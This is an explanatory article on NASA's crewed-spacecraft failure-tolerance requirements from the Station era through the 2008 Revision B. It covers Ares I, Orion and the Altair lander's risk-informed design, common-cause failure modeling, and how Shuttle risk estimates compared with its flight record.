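On the International Space Station, NASA applied the two-failure rule to hazards that could kill or disable the crew. Designers had to ensure that two equipment failures, two mistakes by the crew or ground controllers, or one of each could not cause such harm.

*NASA's Human Rating Requirements*, a 2011 NASA presentation comparing the successive rules, calls the Shuttle and Station approach "fully two failure tolerant". That description is generous to the Shuttle, which had exempt systems and a long list of exceptions. *Trends in Human Spaceflight* describes "isolated two-failure tolerance" in the two programs and adds that it increased complexity.

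The Station also stayed in orbit for years, unlike the Shuttle, and crews repaired it there. Jones says the program relied heavily on maintenance, which resulted in excessive unplanned work for the crew. Other vehicles, including the Shuttle, had to bring up the spare parts, so the Station's reliability depended partly on the reliability of those vehicles.

### The written rules of 1998, 2003 and 2005

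Until the late 1990s, NASA had no general rule about how many failures a crewed spacecraft must survive. A committee formed in 1992 had looked for one in the agency's past practice. Zupp's 1995 report on the committee's work concluded that levels of redundancy had always varied between programs, and even within them, depending on the mission. In 1998, the Johnson Space Center nevertheless set a level in document JSC 28354.

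NASA followed it in 2003 with an agency-wide procedure, NPR 8705.2. According to SpaceNews, NASA called the procedure a "blueprint" for giving the maximum reasonable assurance that future crews would face minimum risk. Revision A came out in 2005. The table gives the main provisions of the three texts.

| Subject | JSC 28354 (1998) | First NPR 8705.2 (2003) | Revision A (2005) |
|---|---|---|---|
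| Failures | Systems critical to crew safety must tolerate two failures. Where that is impractical, no single failure may cause loss of the crew. | No two failures may cause death or permanent disability. | The same, for crew and passengers |
| Human error | No separate rule | Two errors, or one error and one failure, may not cause death or permanent disability. | The same combinations, but only for inadvertent actions |
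| Flight software | No separate rule | Redundant, independently developed software must control the vehicle in phases such as ascent and entry. | Designers must prevent or limit common-cause failures in time-critical software, by any of several methods. |
| Emergency equipment | No separate rule | Does not count toward failure tolerance | Does not count toward failure tolerance |
| Abort and escape | Better than 0.99 probability of safe crew return over the program's life, plus an escape system that works with probability 0.99 | Abort and escape during ascent, and in other phases unless analysis shows they are unnecessary | A ranked list of survival methods that must cover every kind of ascent failure |

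The 1998 text allowed designers to plan for only one failure if tolerating two was impractical. In 2003 NASA dropped that exception, which made the requirement stricter on paper, and extended the requirement from critical systems to "all human-rated space flight systems".

NASA softened the rule on human error in 2005 at the urging of its Crew Office. The 2003 version covered every kind of mistake, including failures to act. The Crew Office argued that similar protections on the Station had been "over-bearing" and had done little for safety. Guarding against every mistake made the system more complicated, and people make more mistakes with complicated systems. Accidental actions, such as throwing the wrong switch, seemed a more serious problem.

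The target of 0.99 covered a program's whole life, which made it much more demanding than it looks. A program of 100 equally risky flights would have a 99% chance of never losing a crew only if the risk per flight were no more than about 1 in 10,000. At Apollo's target of 0.999 per mission, the same program would have about a 90% chance.

The 1998 text also suggests how a vehicle might have reached the target. If the rocket failed on 1 flight in 100, and the escape system saved the crew in 99 of every 100 failures, the program would lose a crew on 1 flight in 10,000. But engineers found it hard to quantify the conditions a crew would face while escaping a failing rocket. Studies of NASA's proposed Orbital Space Plane indicated that 99% was probably unachievable, and NASA removed the number in 2003.

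In 2005 NASA replaced it with requirements that the crew have a way to survive a failure at any point in the ascent, even a complete loss of thrust or control or a catastrophic booster failure. The preferred method was to bring the crew back in the spacecraft they normally used for reentry. The next choice was an escape section that could reenter with the crew inside, and the last was to remove the crew from the vehicle, for example with ejection seats. The Shuttle could not have complied. It had abort options for nearly all of the ascent, but they needed a minimum number of working main engines, and none dealt with a failed booster.

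NASA's 2005 rule excluded emergency equipment from the failure count but did not expressly exclude launch aborts, in which the crew escapes from the rocket. Designers could therefore disagree about whether the ability to abort counted toward a rocket's failure tolerance.

### Commercial rockets and the exceptions of 2005

NASA planned the Orbital Space Plane as a small crewed vehicle that would launch on Delta IV or Atlas V rockets, which companies had designed for satellites. NASA had developed the Saturn V and the Shuttle for human flight, so it could write its safety requirements into them from the start. With a commercial rocket, it had to decide how much of an existing design to change.

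NASA had flown crews before on rockets that were not built to survive any two failures. The rockets for Mercury and Gemini, its first two crewed programs, were converted ballistic missiles. Engineers studied the missiles' past failures, added backups for selected parts such as rate gyros, and installed sensors to warn of a failure in time to abort. The Orbital Space Plane program cited this precedent, and *NASA's Human Rating Requirements* credits that program with beginning to change the agency's thinking.

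Software was one point of conflict. The 2003 rule effectively made the Shuttle's separately written backup software a general requirement, and the commercial rockets had nothing like it. The program argued that other methods could be as reliable, citing the Boeing 777 airliner, which runs essentially the same source code on different processors, with a different compiler for each. It also suggested that the spacecraft's guidance system could take over from the rocket's.

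NASA accepted both ideas in 2005, alongside independent software running on a duplicate computer. The three methods protect against different things. Different compilers and processors can expose a hardware flaw or a translation error, but a mistake in the source code would still be in every copy. The spacecraft's guidance system offers more protection if a different team wrote its software.

For failures in general, Revision A kept two-failure tolerance as the starting point but allowed exceptions. Designers could show that tolerating two failures was impractical, that more failure tolerance would no longer reduce the risk, or that they had controlled the hazard through design for minimum risk. They had to justify each exception.

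The exception for redundancy that no longer reduces risk can apply when one cause could disable every string. In a hypothetical example, each string has a 1 in 100 chance of failing by itself, and an event that disables them all has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring. With two strings, the chance of losing the function is about 11 in 10,000. A third string lowers it only to about 10 in 10,000. If the third string's extra wiring and valves added a new 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, the crew would be no safer with it. A designer who wanted this exception had to compare probabilities, so risk estimates became a formal part of deciding whether the two-failure rule applied.

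Some people at NASA had argued for going further and requiring only a reliability figure. The agency kept a prescribed number of tolerated failures because it could not validate the analyses that would have replaced it.

The NASA Engineering and Safety Center's *Design, Development, Test, and Evaluation (DDT&E) Considerations*, an internal study of how to build safe crewed spacecraft, considered Revision A's approach sound if each failure was unlikely and no common cause could defeat the backups. The second condition is hard to meet because, according to the study, most failures in space systems come from manufacturing flaws, design errors or harsh environments rather than from one component breaking at random. Those causes tend to affect several components together. The study warned that a developer could tolerate the required number of failures and then claim that the system was safe.

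The Center's engineers also thought NASA should apply failure tolerance to a function of the whole spacecraft before deciding how many failures each part must tolerate. For instance, a spacecraft's small thrusters can sometimes replace its main engine, providing a second way to change course without a second engine. If each subsystem has to survive two failures by itself, its designers have no reason to look for backup from other subsystems. They add their own backups, and the spacecraft becomes heavier, more complicated and possibly less reliable.

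## The 2008 revision: why NASA stopped requiring two-failure tolerance everywhere

In the mid-2000s NASA started Constellation, a program to return astronauts to the Moon in a capsule called Orion, launched on a new rocket called Ares I. The 2005 rule let designers argue for exceptions to two-failure tolerance, but according to *NASA's Human Rating Requirements*, Constellation interpreted the rule very strictly. The difficulties that followed led NASA to issue Revision B in May 2008, which lowered the minimum to one-failure tolerance and left analysis to determine whether more was needed.

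### Ares I and Orion under the 2005 rule

Ares I needed either three or four strings of avionics, depending on whether an abort counted toward failure tolerance, a question Revision A did not settle.

Because the strings voted on their results, three could tolerate one failure and four could tolerate two, as on the Shuttle. Three strings were enough to meet the two-failure rule if the crew's escape from a failing rocket counted as protection against the second failure, but otherwise the rocket needed a fourth.

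Extra mass was a problem for Ares I. *Factors which Limit the Value of Additional Redundancy* (Anderson, Stott and colleagues, 2008) explains that the first stage came from the Shuttle's boosters and the upper-stage engine from the Saturn rockets. Engineers could not easily lighten either, so they tried to save mass in the rest of the upper stage.

Orion was already too heavy, and the two-failure rule made this worse. Its subsystem teams had each added three or four redundant strings separately, which the NASA Engineering and Safety Center had warned against. The NASA Office of Inspector General later examined one version of the capsule, the "606 vehicle". The project had taken this version through a formal design review even though an engineering analysis had shown that its weight, power and instrumentation needed to be reduced.

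Skip Hatfield, who managed the Orion project, told reporters that NASA was saving weight by cutting some backup systems, and that this would not make the crew less safe. According to Defense Daily, he said NASA and its contractors would have to change a long-held way of thinking, which he called "almost a dogma".

The Space Station's designers had faced a similar problem on a smaller scale. As Anderson and colleagues recount, an early plan for fighting fires piped carbon dioxide from a central supply to each powered equipment rack. The system had to tolerate a valve sticking shut, and also one opening by accident, which could suffocate the crew, so each rack needed four valves, arranged as they were on Apollo. NASA rejected the design as too expensive and complicated, and used a portable extinguisher that connects to a port in the rack. Anderson and colleagues doubt that this was the best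 solution either, because a crew member has to operate it.

### How much a second backup adds

Constellation also questioned whether the second backup was worth having. *NASA's Human Rating Requirements* reports that, in historical data on launchers, reliability improved markedly from zero-failure to single-failure tolerance but very little from single-failure to two-failure tolerance. The presentation doesn't name a study. The closest match is the analysis of Ares I avionics by Anderson and colleagues, but they modeled the design instead of using launch records.

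The beta-factor model, a standard way to estimate the effect of common-cause failures, shows how such a result can arise. Suppose that each string fails with probability *p* during a mission, and that a share β (beta) of those failures come from causes that disable every string at once. The probability of a common-cause failure is then β*p*. The other failures strike each string independently with probability (1 − β)*p*, so the chance that all *n* strings fail this way is ((1 − β)*p*)ⁿ. For two or more strings, the probability of losing the function is about

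P(*n*) ≈ β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)ⁿ

This slightly overstates the risk because it double-counts the very rare missions on which both happen. With only one string, the probability is *p*.

If *p* is 0.01 and β is 0.1, the common-cause part is 0.001 and the independent part is 0.009 per string. Two strings both fail with probability 0.001 + 0.009², or about 0.00108, and three strings all fail with probability 0.001 + 0.009³, or about 0.00100. The table compares this case with others.

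| Strings | *p* = 0.01, β = 0 | *p* = 0.01, β = 0.025 | *p* = 0.01, β = 0.1 | *p* = 0.1, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Two | 0.0001 | 0.00035 | 0.00108 | 0.0181 |
| Three | 0.000001 | 0.00025 | 0.00100 | 0.0107 |
| Four | 0.00000001 | 0.00025 | 0.00100 | 0.0101 |

If strings fail independently and *p* is 0.01, each added string cuts the risk by 99%. If β is 0.1, the second string cuts the risk by 89%, and the third cuts the remaining risk by only 7%. The risk never falls below β*p*, however many strings the designers add.

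A third string reduces risk more when each string is less reliable. In the last column, where each string fails on 1 mission in 10, it cuts the risk by about 41%. Mission length therefore matters, because avionics have more time to fail on a longer mission. Ares I would fly for less than ten minutes, while NASA was planning lunar missions of up to six months.

The NASA Engineering and Safety Center published a similar example in 2007, in which equipment that fails 20 times per million hours is used on a 5,000-hour mission, so each string has about a 1 in 10 chance of failing. If only random failures mattered, two strings would be 10 times as reliable as one, and three strings 100 times. The Center estimated that common causes reduce the improvement to 5 times for two strings and 9 times for three. The beta-factor model gives nearly the same figures, 5.5 and 9.3, if β is 0.1.

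The Center concluded that a backup of a different design would help much more than a third or fourth copy, even if it worked only 90% of the time. The same is true in the model. With *p* at 0.01 and β at 0.1, a third copy lowers the risk from 0.00108 to 0.00100. Adding instead a dissimilar backup that fails 1 time in 10, for unrelated reasons, lowers it to about 0.00011.

### How far to trust the model

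The beta-factor model assumes that a common cause disables every string, although in practice one may survive. In the example with *p* at 0.01 and β at 0.1, the model gives a 93% chance that a third string has failed if two have. The Center cites data from nuclear power plants in which the equivalent figure is 57%. If spacecraft are similar, a third string reduces risk considerably more than the model predicts.

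The model also overstates the benefit of extra strings. It assumes every switch to a backup succeeds, and it leaves out the new ways to fail that come with the added wiring, valves and software.

The value of β is also uncertain. According to Anderson and colleagues, the Shuttle's risk assessment used 2.5% for electronics, a level the program reached only after decades of improvement. They also used a general figure of 3.09% from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Jones's *Design for Reliability (DfR) in Space Life Support* (2023) cites a study that found 11% of 473 problems on 40 Shuttle flights were common-cause failures. Jones adds that design errors and other common causes accounted for about half the problems with the Station's oxygen generator.

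The last two figures describe problems and repairs, most of which didn't cause a complete loss of function, so they are not direct estimates of β. But they show how widely β could vary. With *p* at 0.01, raising β from 0.025 to 0.1 roughly triples the risk for two strings. If β were 0.5, a backup would only halve the risk.

### The Ares I avionics study

Constellation's engineers first studied the question in September 2006. They assumed that Ares I as a whole could fail its mission no more than once in 500 flights, and wanted the avionics to add almost nothing to that risk. According to Anderson and colleagues, this led to a reliability goal of 0.99995 for the avionics, or 1 failure in 20,000 flights.

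A later study modeled the original four-string design and simpler alternatives in detail, using deliberately long mission times and including common-cause failures based on Shuttle data. However the backups were arranged, going beyond single-failure tolerance made a negligible difference because common-cause failures limited reliability.

The single-failure-tolerant design had an estimated chance of losing the mission of about 1 in 7,200 if common causes accounted for 10% of failures. If they accounted for 2.5%, as on the Shuttle, the chance was about 1 in 15,000. Reaching 1 in 20,000 would have required a common-cause share of about 1%, which Anderson and colleagues thought might be impossible.

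They considered three strings sufficient even though these figures fall short of the original goal. The shortfall made little difference to the rocket's overall failure rate. If the rest of the rocket fails on 1 flight in 500, adding avionics that fail on 1 in 15,000 raises the total only to about 1 in 484. Constellation's safety board approved the change to three strings.

The study measured loss of mission, while the two-failure rule was meant to protect the crew. A crew might survive an avionics failure during launch by aborting, so the figures don't directly show how much a fourth string would have improved crew safety.

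Anderson and colleagues also describe a case in which a design with less failure tolerance had higher estimated reliability. Eight small valves controlled the larger valves that fed fuel and oxidizer to the upper-stage engine, and this arrangement tolerated one failure. Somebody proposed replacing all eight with a single three-way valve to save cost and weight. The single valve had no failure tolerance, but the study found that it was less likely to fail than the set of eight. The most reliable option was another design, which tolerated more failures than the single valve but did not fully meet the single-failure requirement.

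### The wording of Revision B

Revision B required a space system to "provide failure tolerance to catastrophic events (minimum of one failure tolerant)". *RS Classic* (2010), a blog post that a NASA safety engineer wrote in 2008, quotes the full text. An "integrated design and safety analysis" had to determine the exact level, "one, two or more", and whether to use similar or dissimilar redundancy. Revision B also exempted hazards controlled through design for minimum risk, on much the same terms as the current standard.

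The 2005 rule required designers to start at two-failure tolerance and justify any exception. Revision B lowered the starting point to one failure. Designers no longer needed an exception to stop there, but they still had to justify that choice with an analysis of the whole system.

NASA also ruled that an escape during launch could not count toward failure tolerance, but that ending a mission early and returning from orbit could. With the minimum set at one failure, Ares I needed three strings. It would have needed four if NASA had excluded all aborts and kept the two-failure rule.

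Revision B still required that the crew be able to abort at any point from the launch pad to orbit. This capability had to cover at least a complete loss of thrust and a loss of control over the rocket's attitude or flight path. NASA removed the older provisions for ejection seats and similar means of escape because every design Constellation studied used a capsule that could separate from its rocket.

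The revision was part of a wider move away from detailed instructions. The number of technical requirements for human-rating fell from about 51 to about 32, but programs had to do more analysis. According to *NASA's Human Rating Requirements*, reliability became a commodity "like mass or power". Designers could use limited mass for the backups that reduced risk most, instead of adding the same number of backups to every system.

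NASA explains the requirement in similar terms today. It is meant to produce the safest practical design for a mission. Mass, volume, cost and schedule always limit the design, so designers must consider the whole system to decide where failure tolerance is most useful.

### Orion starts with one failure

Orion's engineers had begun working this way before NASA issued the revision. *Saving spaceship Orion* (2007) describes an exercise called the Zero Base Vehicle, which Constellation had reviewed by October 2007. Engineers reduced the capsule to the minimum needed for a short lunar mission. Systems that protected the crew had to tolerate one failure, while systems needed only for completing the mission did not have to tolerate any.

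They then used some of the saved mass to restore, or "buy back," capabilities. NASA's mission operations staff helped choose which ones. A team that wanted another backup had to show that the spacecraft needed it to meet its mission objectives or reliability goals.

*NASA's Human Rating Requirements* describes Orion's weight-saving exercise as an application of Revision B, but also says the revision incorporated early lessons from Orion. The dates fit the second account better. NASA changed the rule partly because its engineers had already found another way to design the capsule.

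Orion still ended up with two-failure tolerance in its key high-risk systems, including the avionics. In some other critical systems, engineers accepted one-failure tolerance and added cross-strapping, which lets parts of one string work with parts of another. If the computer in string A fails, followed by the valve controller in string B, neither string can work on its own, but cross-strapping lets B's computer operate A's valve controller.

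Cross-strapping allowed some systems to keep working at a reduced level after a second failure, but it did not protect against every pair of failures. If both computers failed, for example, there would be no working computer left to connect. Cross-strapping can also create new shared weaknesses, as the Orbiter's power connections had shown.

Orion also had a series of backup methods for reentry. If the normal computer guidance failed, the crew could use simpler ones, ending with a ballistic entry under manual control. These methods did not require another complete copy of the guidance system.

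By December 2007 the weight problem looked much less severe. *Orion/Ares Stack Moves Preliminary Design* (Morring, 2007) reports that engineers expected the rocket and capsule to meet their payload target with thousands of pounds to spare. It attributes this to a lot of "scrubbing and starting over", so cutting backups was probably only part of the reason.

### Human error and backup software

NASA changed the rule on human error in the same way. The 2005 text required protection against two inadvertent actions by the crew or ground controllers. Revision B set a minimum of one and required programs to analyze which errors were likely and how serious they would be. That analysis could justify protecting against more than one.

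NASA dropped redundancy as an absolute requirement for software. The space system now had to be able to limit dangerous behavior by critical software, but the program could choose how. Constellation had carried out an agency-wide study of whether its vehicles needed backup flight software, and the answer differed between the rocket and the capsule.

Ares I did not need a backup system. Its flight was short, and the engineers judged the risk of a software failure too low to justify the expense of one, given the size and complexity of the code and the methods used to write it. Orion did need a backup, with different hardware and software, for launch, reentry and some maneuvers in space, when there would not be enough time to restore the main system.

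Orion's backup only had to keep the crew alive until the main software recovered, so it did not copy everything the main software did. The crew would also have manual controls for breathing air, communications and essential electrical power that worked without any computer.

### Why NASA kept a minimum

The NASA Engineering and Safety Center had advised against relying on any single kind of safety requirement. Its 2007 study, requested by the Johnson Space Center's Astronaut Office, recommended combining failure tolerance, a limit on the probability of failure, and proven practices for design, manufacturing, testing and operation. Each could catch problems that the others missed. Counting the failures a system can tolerate does not show how likely a combination of failures is, and neither that count nor a probability estimate ensures that technicians assemble the hardware correctly.

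The Center valued a probability estimate more for the analysis behind it than for the number itself. To produce one, engineers have to investigate how a system might fail, and they can use the results to compare designs and find weak points. The Center also recommended choosing backups for safety differently from backups for completing a mission. A second copy of the same system, with full performance, may be best for continuing the mission, but a simpler and different system is usually better for getting the crew home.

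NASA still refused to replace the failure count with a reliability requirement, because it could not validate the analysis that such a requirement would depend on. To show with 95% confidence that a spacecraft loses its crew on fewer than 1 flight in 1,000, NASA would need about 3,000 flights without a loss, and the Shuttle flew 135. Common-cause failures are especially hard to check this way. In the earlier example with *p* at 0.01 and β at 0.1, a two-string system fails about once in 925 missions, so a program would probably end before anyone saw a failure.

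The beta-factor model also helps explain why tolerating one failure is a reasonable minimum. Suppose analysts think a string fails on 1 mission in 10,000, but the true figure is 1 in 100. With only that string, the risk to the crew is 100 times what they expected. With a second string and β at 0.1, the crew is lost on about 1 mission in 925. A third string would improve this only to about 1 in 1,000. NASA does not give this calculation as its reason. The first backup would also help much less if β were high.

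*RS Classic*, written by an engineer, argues that the revision went too far. Under the old rule, a contractor had to provide redundancy or justify each place where it was missing. The new wording depended heavily on probabilistic risk assessment, which the engineer considered useful but had often seen misused. This was not necessarily the analysts' fault, because others gave them poor data or wanted an answer without trying to understand what it meant. The engineer argued that requirements should be "clear and verifiable".

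This objection is serious, because reviewers can check a failure count more easily than a risk model full of assumptions. But the old rule also depended on judgment once designers asked for exceptions, as they often did on the Shuttle.

The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel (2009), an independent group that advises NASA and Congress, did not list the new failure-tolerance rule among the critical issues in its report for 2008. It did raise the human-rating of commercial spacecraft, which were not yet subject to NASA's requirements. The Panel concluded that nobody had shown these vehicles were suitable for carrying NASA's astronauts.

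Jones makes the opposite criticism of NASA. He argues that even a fixed requirement to tolerate one or two failures can increase risk, because automatic backups need extra sensors, controllers and software that can fail in ways engineers do not fully understand. Meeting the requirement can also make people overconfident. He would first set a required reliability, then test the equipment long enough to measure its failure rate, and add backups only if that rate is too high.

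His own evidence also shows why NASA was reluctant to rely on predictions. Life-support equipment on the Space Station almost always failed more often than engineers had predicted, usually about ten times as often. Longer testing before launch might have revealed this, but the Station's water recycling system had only 30 hours of integrated testing before it went into service.

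## Risk-informed design at work: the Altair lunar lander, 2007 to 2009

Altair was Constellation's lander, meant to carry crews from lunar orbit to the Moon's surface and back. NASA set up the project in April 2007, about a year before it lowered the minimum to one-failure tolerance. Altair's engineers used risk-informed design from the start, choosing where to add backups, margin or testing by how much each would reduce the estimated risk.

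NASA normally designs a spacecraft to meet a full list of requirements. If the result is too heavy, as Orion was, engineers have trouble deciding what to remove. *Altair Lunar Lander Development Status* (Laurini and Connolly, 2009) explains that Altair's engineers instead started with a minimal vehicle that could do the mission. They then made improvements, recording how much mass each one added and how it affected the risk. They took this approach partly from the NASA Engineering and Safety Center's 2007 study.

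### The first cycle: a lander with no backups

The lander had to take four people and 500 kg of payload to the lunar surface, support the crew for seven days and return them to Orion. It could weigh no more than 45,000 kg. The first design used single-string systems, which have no backups, and made no provision for anything going wrong.

Connolly stresses in *Key Challenges and Opportunities in Developing the Altair Lunar Lander* that nobody would ever consider flying this vehicle. *The Altair Design and Minimum Functionality Approach* (Hansen and Connolly, 2008) gives two reasons for designing it anyway. If even the bare lander had been too heavy, NASA would have learned early that its rockets or mission plan had to change. The design also gave engineers a baseline for judging each improvement.

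The first version left only 331 kg for payload. It had a separate living module in the middle of the lander, close to the ground, and the structure around that space weighed too much. The engineers combined the living quarters with the ascent cabin and added an airlock that the crew could leave on the Moon. The revised lander left 3,652 kg for payload, but its estimated probability of loss of crew (LOC) was 1 in 6.

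### The second cycle: spending mass on crew safety

In the second cycle, engineers listed the hazards that could kill the crew, such as a crash, a fire or the loss of breathable air, and the single failures that could cause them. *Lunar Landing Operational Risk Model*, by Mattenberger, Putney and colleagues, describes the software that turned these lists into an estimate of risk. For each component, the software combined a predicted failure rate, the time the component had to run and what the lander could still do if that component failed.

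The team then looked for ways to reduce the largest risks. They could have another part of the lander do the job, use a different kind of system, choose a more reliable part, do more testing, or add a second string. They compared the options by mass and by change in risk. In an invented example, a spare pump weighs 100 kg and cuts LOC by 2 in 1,000, while a 5 kg shutoff valve cuts it by 1 in 1,000. The pump removes more risk, but the valve removes ten times as much per kilogram, so the team would add the valve first.

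The engineers added about 1,300 kg this way, or 3% of the lander's mass, and cut the estimated risk of loss of crew (LOC) from 1 in 6 to 1 in 206. The target was 1 in 250. Working out the design in more detail added another 680 kg. That left 1,671 kg for payload, more than three times the minimum.

Laurini and Connolly concluded that full redundancy was usually the heaviest way to reduce LOC and frequently not the most effective. However, the 34-fold improvement partly reflects the starting point, since any competent designer would have added some protection to a lander with none. Laurini and Connolly also give no figures for an Altair designed to tolerate a fixed number of failures, so the results do not show how much mass the method saved.

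### How the life-support engineers chose

*Altair Lander Life Support*, by Anderson, Rotter and colleagues, follows one subsystem through all three cycles. Their first problem was deciding which failures counted as LOC, because almost every part of a single-string life-support system keeps the crew alive. Even a failed waste system could eventually kill the crew through infection or toxic gas.

The engineers counted a failure as loss of crew (LOC) only if it would threaten life within a few hours. If the danger would take days to develop, the crew could make a normal ascent and reach Orion, so the failure counted as loss of mission. This distinction is sensible, but it depends on the ascent going well, and it reduces the LOC estimate without changing any hardware.

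The table gives the main changes in the second cycle.

| Failure | Change | Type of protection |
|---|---|---|
| The cabin's pressure relief valve opens while the crew sleeps | A second valve closes automatically if pressure drops quickly | Isolation |
| The line that flushes nitrogen from the suit circuit leaks into space | The line empties into the cabin instead | Rerouting |
| A carbon dioxide scrubber leaks into space | Each of the two scrubbers gets its own vent line and shutoff valve | Isolation |
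| An oxygen tank for the ascent fails | A second tank | Backup |
| The oxygen sensor gives a false reading | Two more sensors, so that two can outvote one | Backup |
| The compressor that drives air through the scrubbers stops | A spare compressor and controller | Backup |
| The lander has too little power to run a compressor | Masks that absorb carbon dioxide as the crew exhale | Dissimilar backup |

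Some protection needed no new equipment. If the cabin developed a small leak that nobody could find, the crew could put on their spacesuits and breathe from the suit circuit until they reached Orion. Rerouting the flushing line needed almost none, though it might use extra nitrogen to keep the cabin's oxygen level safe.

The engineers considered replacing the compressor with several smaller ones that could share the work after a failure, but estimated that these would weigh more than two full-size compressors. In many cases a second copy of the same part was the lightest solution, because they had already chosen an efficient design for the first. Most spares stayed off until needed, so they added little to the demand for power and cooling. Life support was therefore a partial exception to the lesson about redundancy.

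### The third cycle: protecting the mission

The third cycle applied the same method to loss of mission, with a target of 1 in 75. Loss of mission proved harder to define. The team settled on eight objectives and counted a failure to meet any one of them as a lost mission.

A mission also counted as lost if the crew had to leave early because a vital function no longer had a backup. With two oxygen tanks, one failure would not harm the crew but would send them home, so the engineers added a third. They also went from two flight computers to three. Risk analysis had led them back to three strings for some functions, but not all. They judged the single nitrogen tank reliable enough, and managers refused to count a failed waste system as a lost mission.

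One of the better solutions used equipment from one subsystem to back up another. The lander's sublimator, which cooled the vehicle by releasing water vapor into space, drew on a single water tank. If that tank failed, the lander would not survive the ascent. The engineers redesigned the drinking-water tank so that it could supply the sublimator in an emergency, which gave the cooling system a backup without adding another specialized tank.

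The three cycles took about two years, and the lander still had 1,254 kg available for payload at the end. The engineers kept the overall layout fixed so that they could compare one improvement with another. Laurini and Connolly acknowledge that a team can start to treat such a provisional layout as final. In 2008, five aerospace companies designed their own minimum landers and safety improvements from the same requirements. They found places where NASA's first design could lose still more mass, and others where it needed more to do its basic job.

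### What the estimate left out

The single cooling tank also shows a weakness in the figure of 1 in 206. The second cycle was supposed to deal with failures that could kill the crew, but the team had not finished that work, and the single tank remained. The analysis also had not led the life-support engineers to plan for fighting a fire, and they added an extinguisher only in the third cycle. Connolly notes that the LOC figures came from simplified models and covered only the risks the team had identified.

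Landing was a bigger gap. In the first cycle, the team had entered a deliberately pessimistic guess for its risk, intending to replace it later. As engineers reduced the other risks, landing became the largest contributor to both LOC and loss of mission. Mattenberger and colleagues could not tell whether the lander had a real design problem or the guess was too pessimistic.

Analyzing components could not settle this. If a part fails at a constant rate λ, the probability that it fails within time *t* is 1 − e^(−λ*t*). A part that fails 20 times per million hours has only a 1 in 200,000 chance of failing during a 15-minute landing. But the lander can still crash with every part working if the crew takes too long to choose a site or a sensor misses a boulder. A second or third computer would not prevent either mistake.

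The steps of a landing also affect one another through time and propellant. If the lander takes longer to pitch up so that its sensors can scan the ground, the crew have less time to study the results. By the time they choose a site, they may no longer have enough propellant to reach it. An event tree, which assigns probabilities to a branching series of successes and failures, would need a huge number of branches to represent these interactions.

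Mattenberger and colleagues instead began building a simulation that would run thousands of landings with random terrain, delays and sensor errors. In each run the lander would touch down safely, abort and save the crew, or lose them. The early version used the following guesses, among others:

- The lander takes 15 to 30 seconds to pitch up.
- The crew take 10 to 30 seconds to choose a site.
- The final touchdown succeeds 99.9% of the time.
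- An emergency abort succeeds 90% of the time.

With the last two figures, a failed touchdown would kill the crew on 1 mission in 10,000. If touchdown succeeded only 99% of the time, the risk would rise to 1 in 1,000, a quarter of the LOC allowance of 1 in 250. The simulation helped show which guesses mattered most, but it could not yet replace the original estimate of landing risk.

Past attempts to land on the Moon give some reason for pessimism. Aerospace America reports 28 successes in 58 attempts since 1958. That record is a poor guide to Altair's exact risk because it includes robotic landers, which had no pilot to steer around a crater. All six Apollo crews who attempted a landing succeeded. Altair never flew, because Constellation ended in 2010.

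### The Shuttle's estimates against its record

The Shuttle is a better test of NASA's risk estimates because it flew often enough to reveal some of its dangers. The estimates varied widely.

| Estimate | Chance of losing the vehicle and crew per flight |
|---|---|
| Early analysis by Wiggins | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Early analysis by Weatherwax | 1 in 35 |
| Limited PRA, 1995 | 1 in 131 |
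| Limited PRA, 1998 | 1 in 234 |
| PRA presented in 2006 | 1 in 67 |
| PRA of 2009 | 1 in 85 |
| Later reassessment of the first flight | 1 in 12 |

*2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview* (Hamlin, Canga and colleagues) gives the 2009 estimate a range of 1 in 59 to 1 in 123 and describes it as consistent with the two losses in the first 129 flights, or 1 in 65. This agreement is weak evidence that the model was right, because two losses in 129 flights are compatible, at 95% confidence, with an average risk from about 1 in 530 to 1 in 18. The analysts also built the model after both accidents, knowing what had destroyed the vehicles.

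In the 2009 model, micrometeoroids and orbital debris accounted for 31% of the risk, failures of the main engines for 13%, debris striking the vehicle during ascent for 10%, and crew error during entry for 7%. Common-cause failure of the electrical power system in orbit, the kind of problem the avionics designers had focused on, accounted for less than 2%.

*Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used a PRA informed by 30 years of flights to estimate the Shuttle's risk at earlier points in the program. The risk did not fall much during the first 25 flights, because NASA had not addressed its main causes. It fell in steps, mostly after the accidents, and by the end it was almost ten times lower than at the start. It also rose at times, as in the late 1990s, when NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the external tank and the resulting debris raised the estimated risk by about 80%.

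If every early flight had carried a 1 in 12 risk, the Shuttle would have had only about a 12% chance of completing its first 24 flights without a loss. NASA may have been lucky, or the reassessed risk may be somewhat too high.

Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, estimated how much a careful PRA would have underestimated the risk at the time. They took the later model and lowered the risks from ascent debris and solid rocket motors, as if the accidents had not revealed them. Just before *Challenger*'s last flight, the actual risk was about five times what such a PRA would have predicted. Before the 87th flight, in 1997, it was still about three times the predicted risk.

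These ratios depend on what the analysts assume people could have known. Engineers had warned about the booster joint before *Challenger*, so that risk was known but underestimated. A PRA that accounted for the warnings might have produced an estimate closer to the actual risk.

In *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems*, Williams, Ross and Nieberding blame much of the optimism on models that left out human causes. They reviewed more than 50 failures and other serious incidents, mostly involving rockets and spacecraft, and found that faulty components were a relatively minor root cause. In 1999, for example, a Titan rocket's upper stage tumbled because someone had entered a wrong constant in its flight software and several checks missed it.

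The 2009 Shuttle PRA did include crew mistakes, but it is much harder to estimate how often engineers will misread a test or managers will accept a bad design. When Williams and colleagues tried their method on the Titan IV with that upper stage, it predicted a 4.5% failure rate against an actual 6.7%. The total was fairly close, but the scores for individual causes differed considerably from what had happened.

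### How much to allow for optimism

Benjamin and colleagues found similar gaps in other programs. Early in the Atlas rocket's history, the total risk was about three times the known risk. The ratio was about ten for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, which were developed under extreme time pressure. Delta had almost no gap, because its designers had replaced the parts that proved unreliable on its predecessor, Thor, which failed in five of its first ten launches.

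A 1975 study of nuclear reactors predicted one core melt per 20,000 years of reactor operation. The actual rate has been about one per 5,000 years, four times as high. That ratio is imprecise because it is based on only three accidents, but it also suggests that the risk was underestimated.

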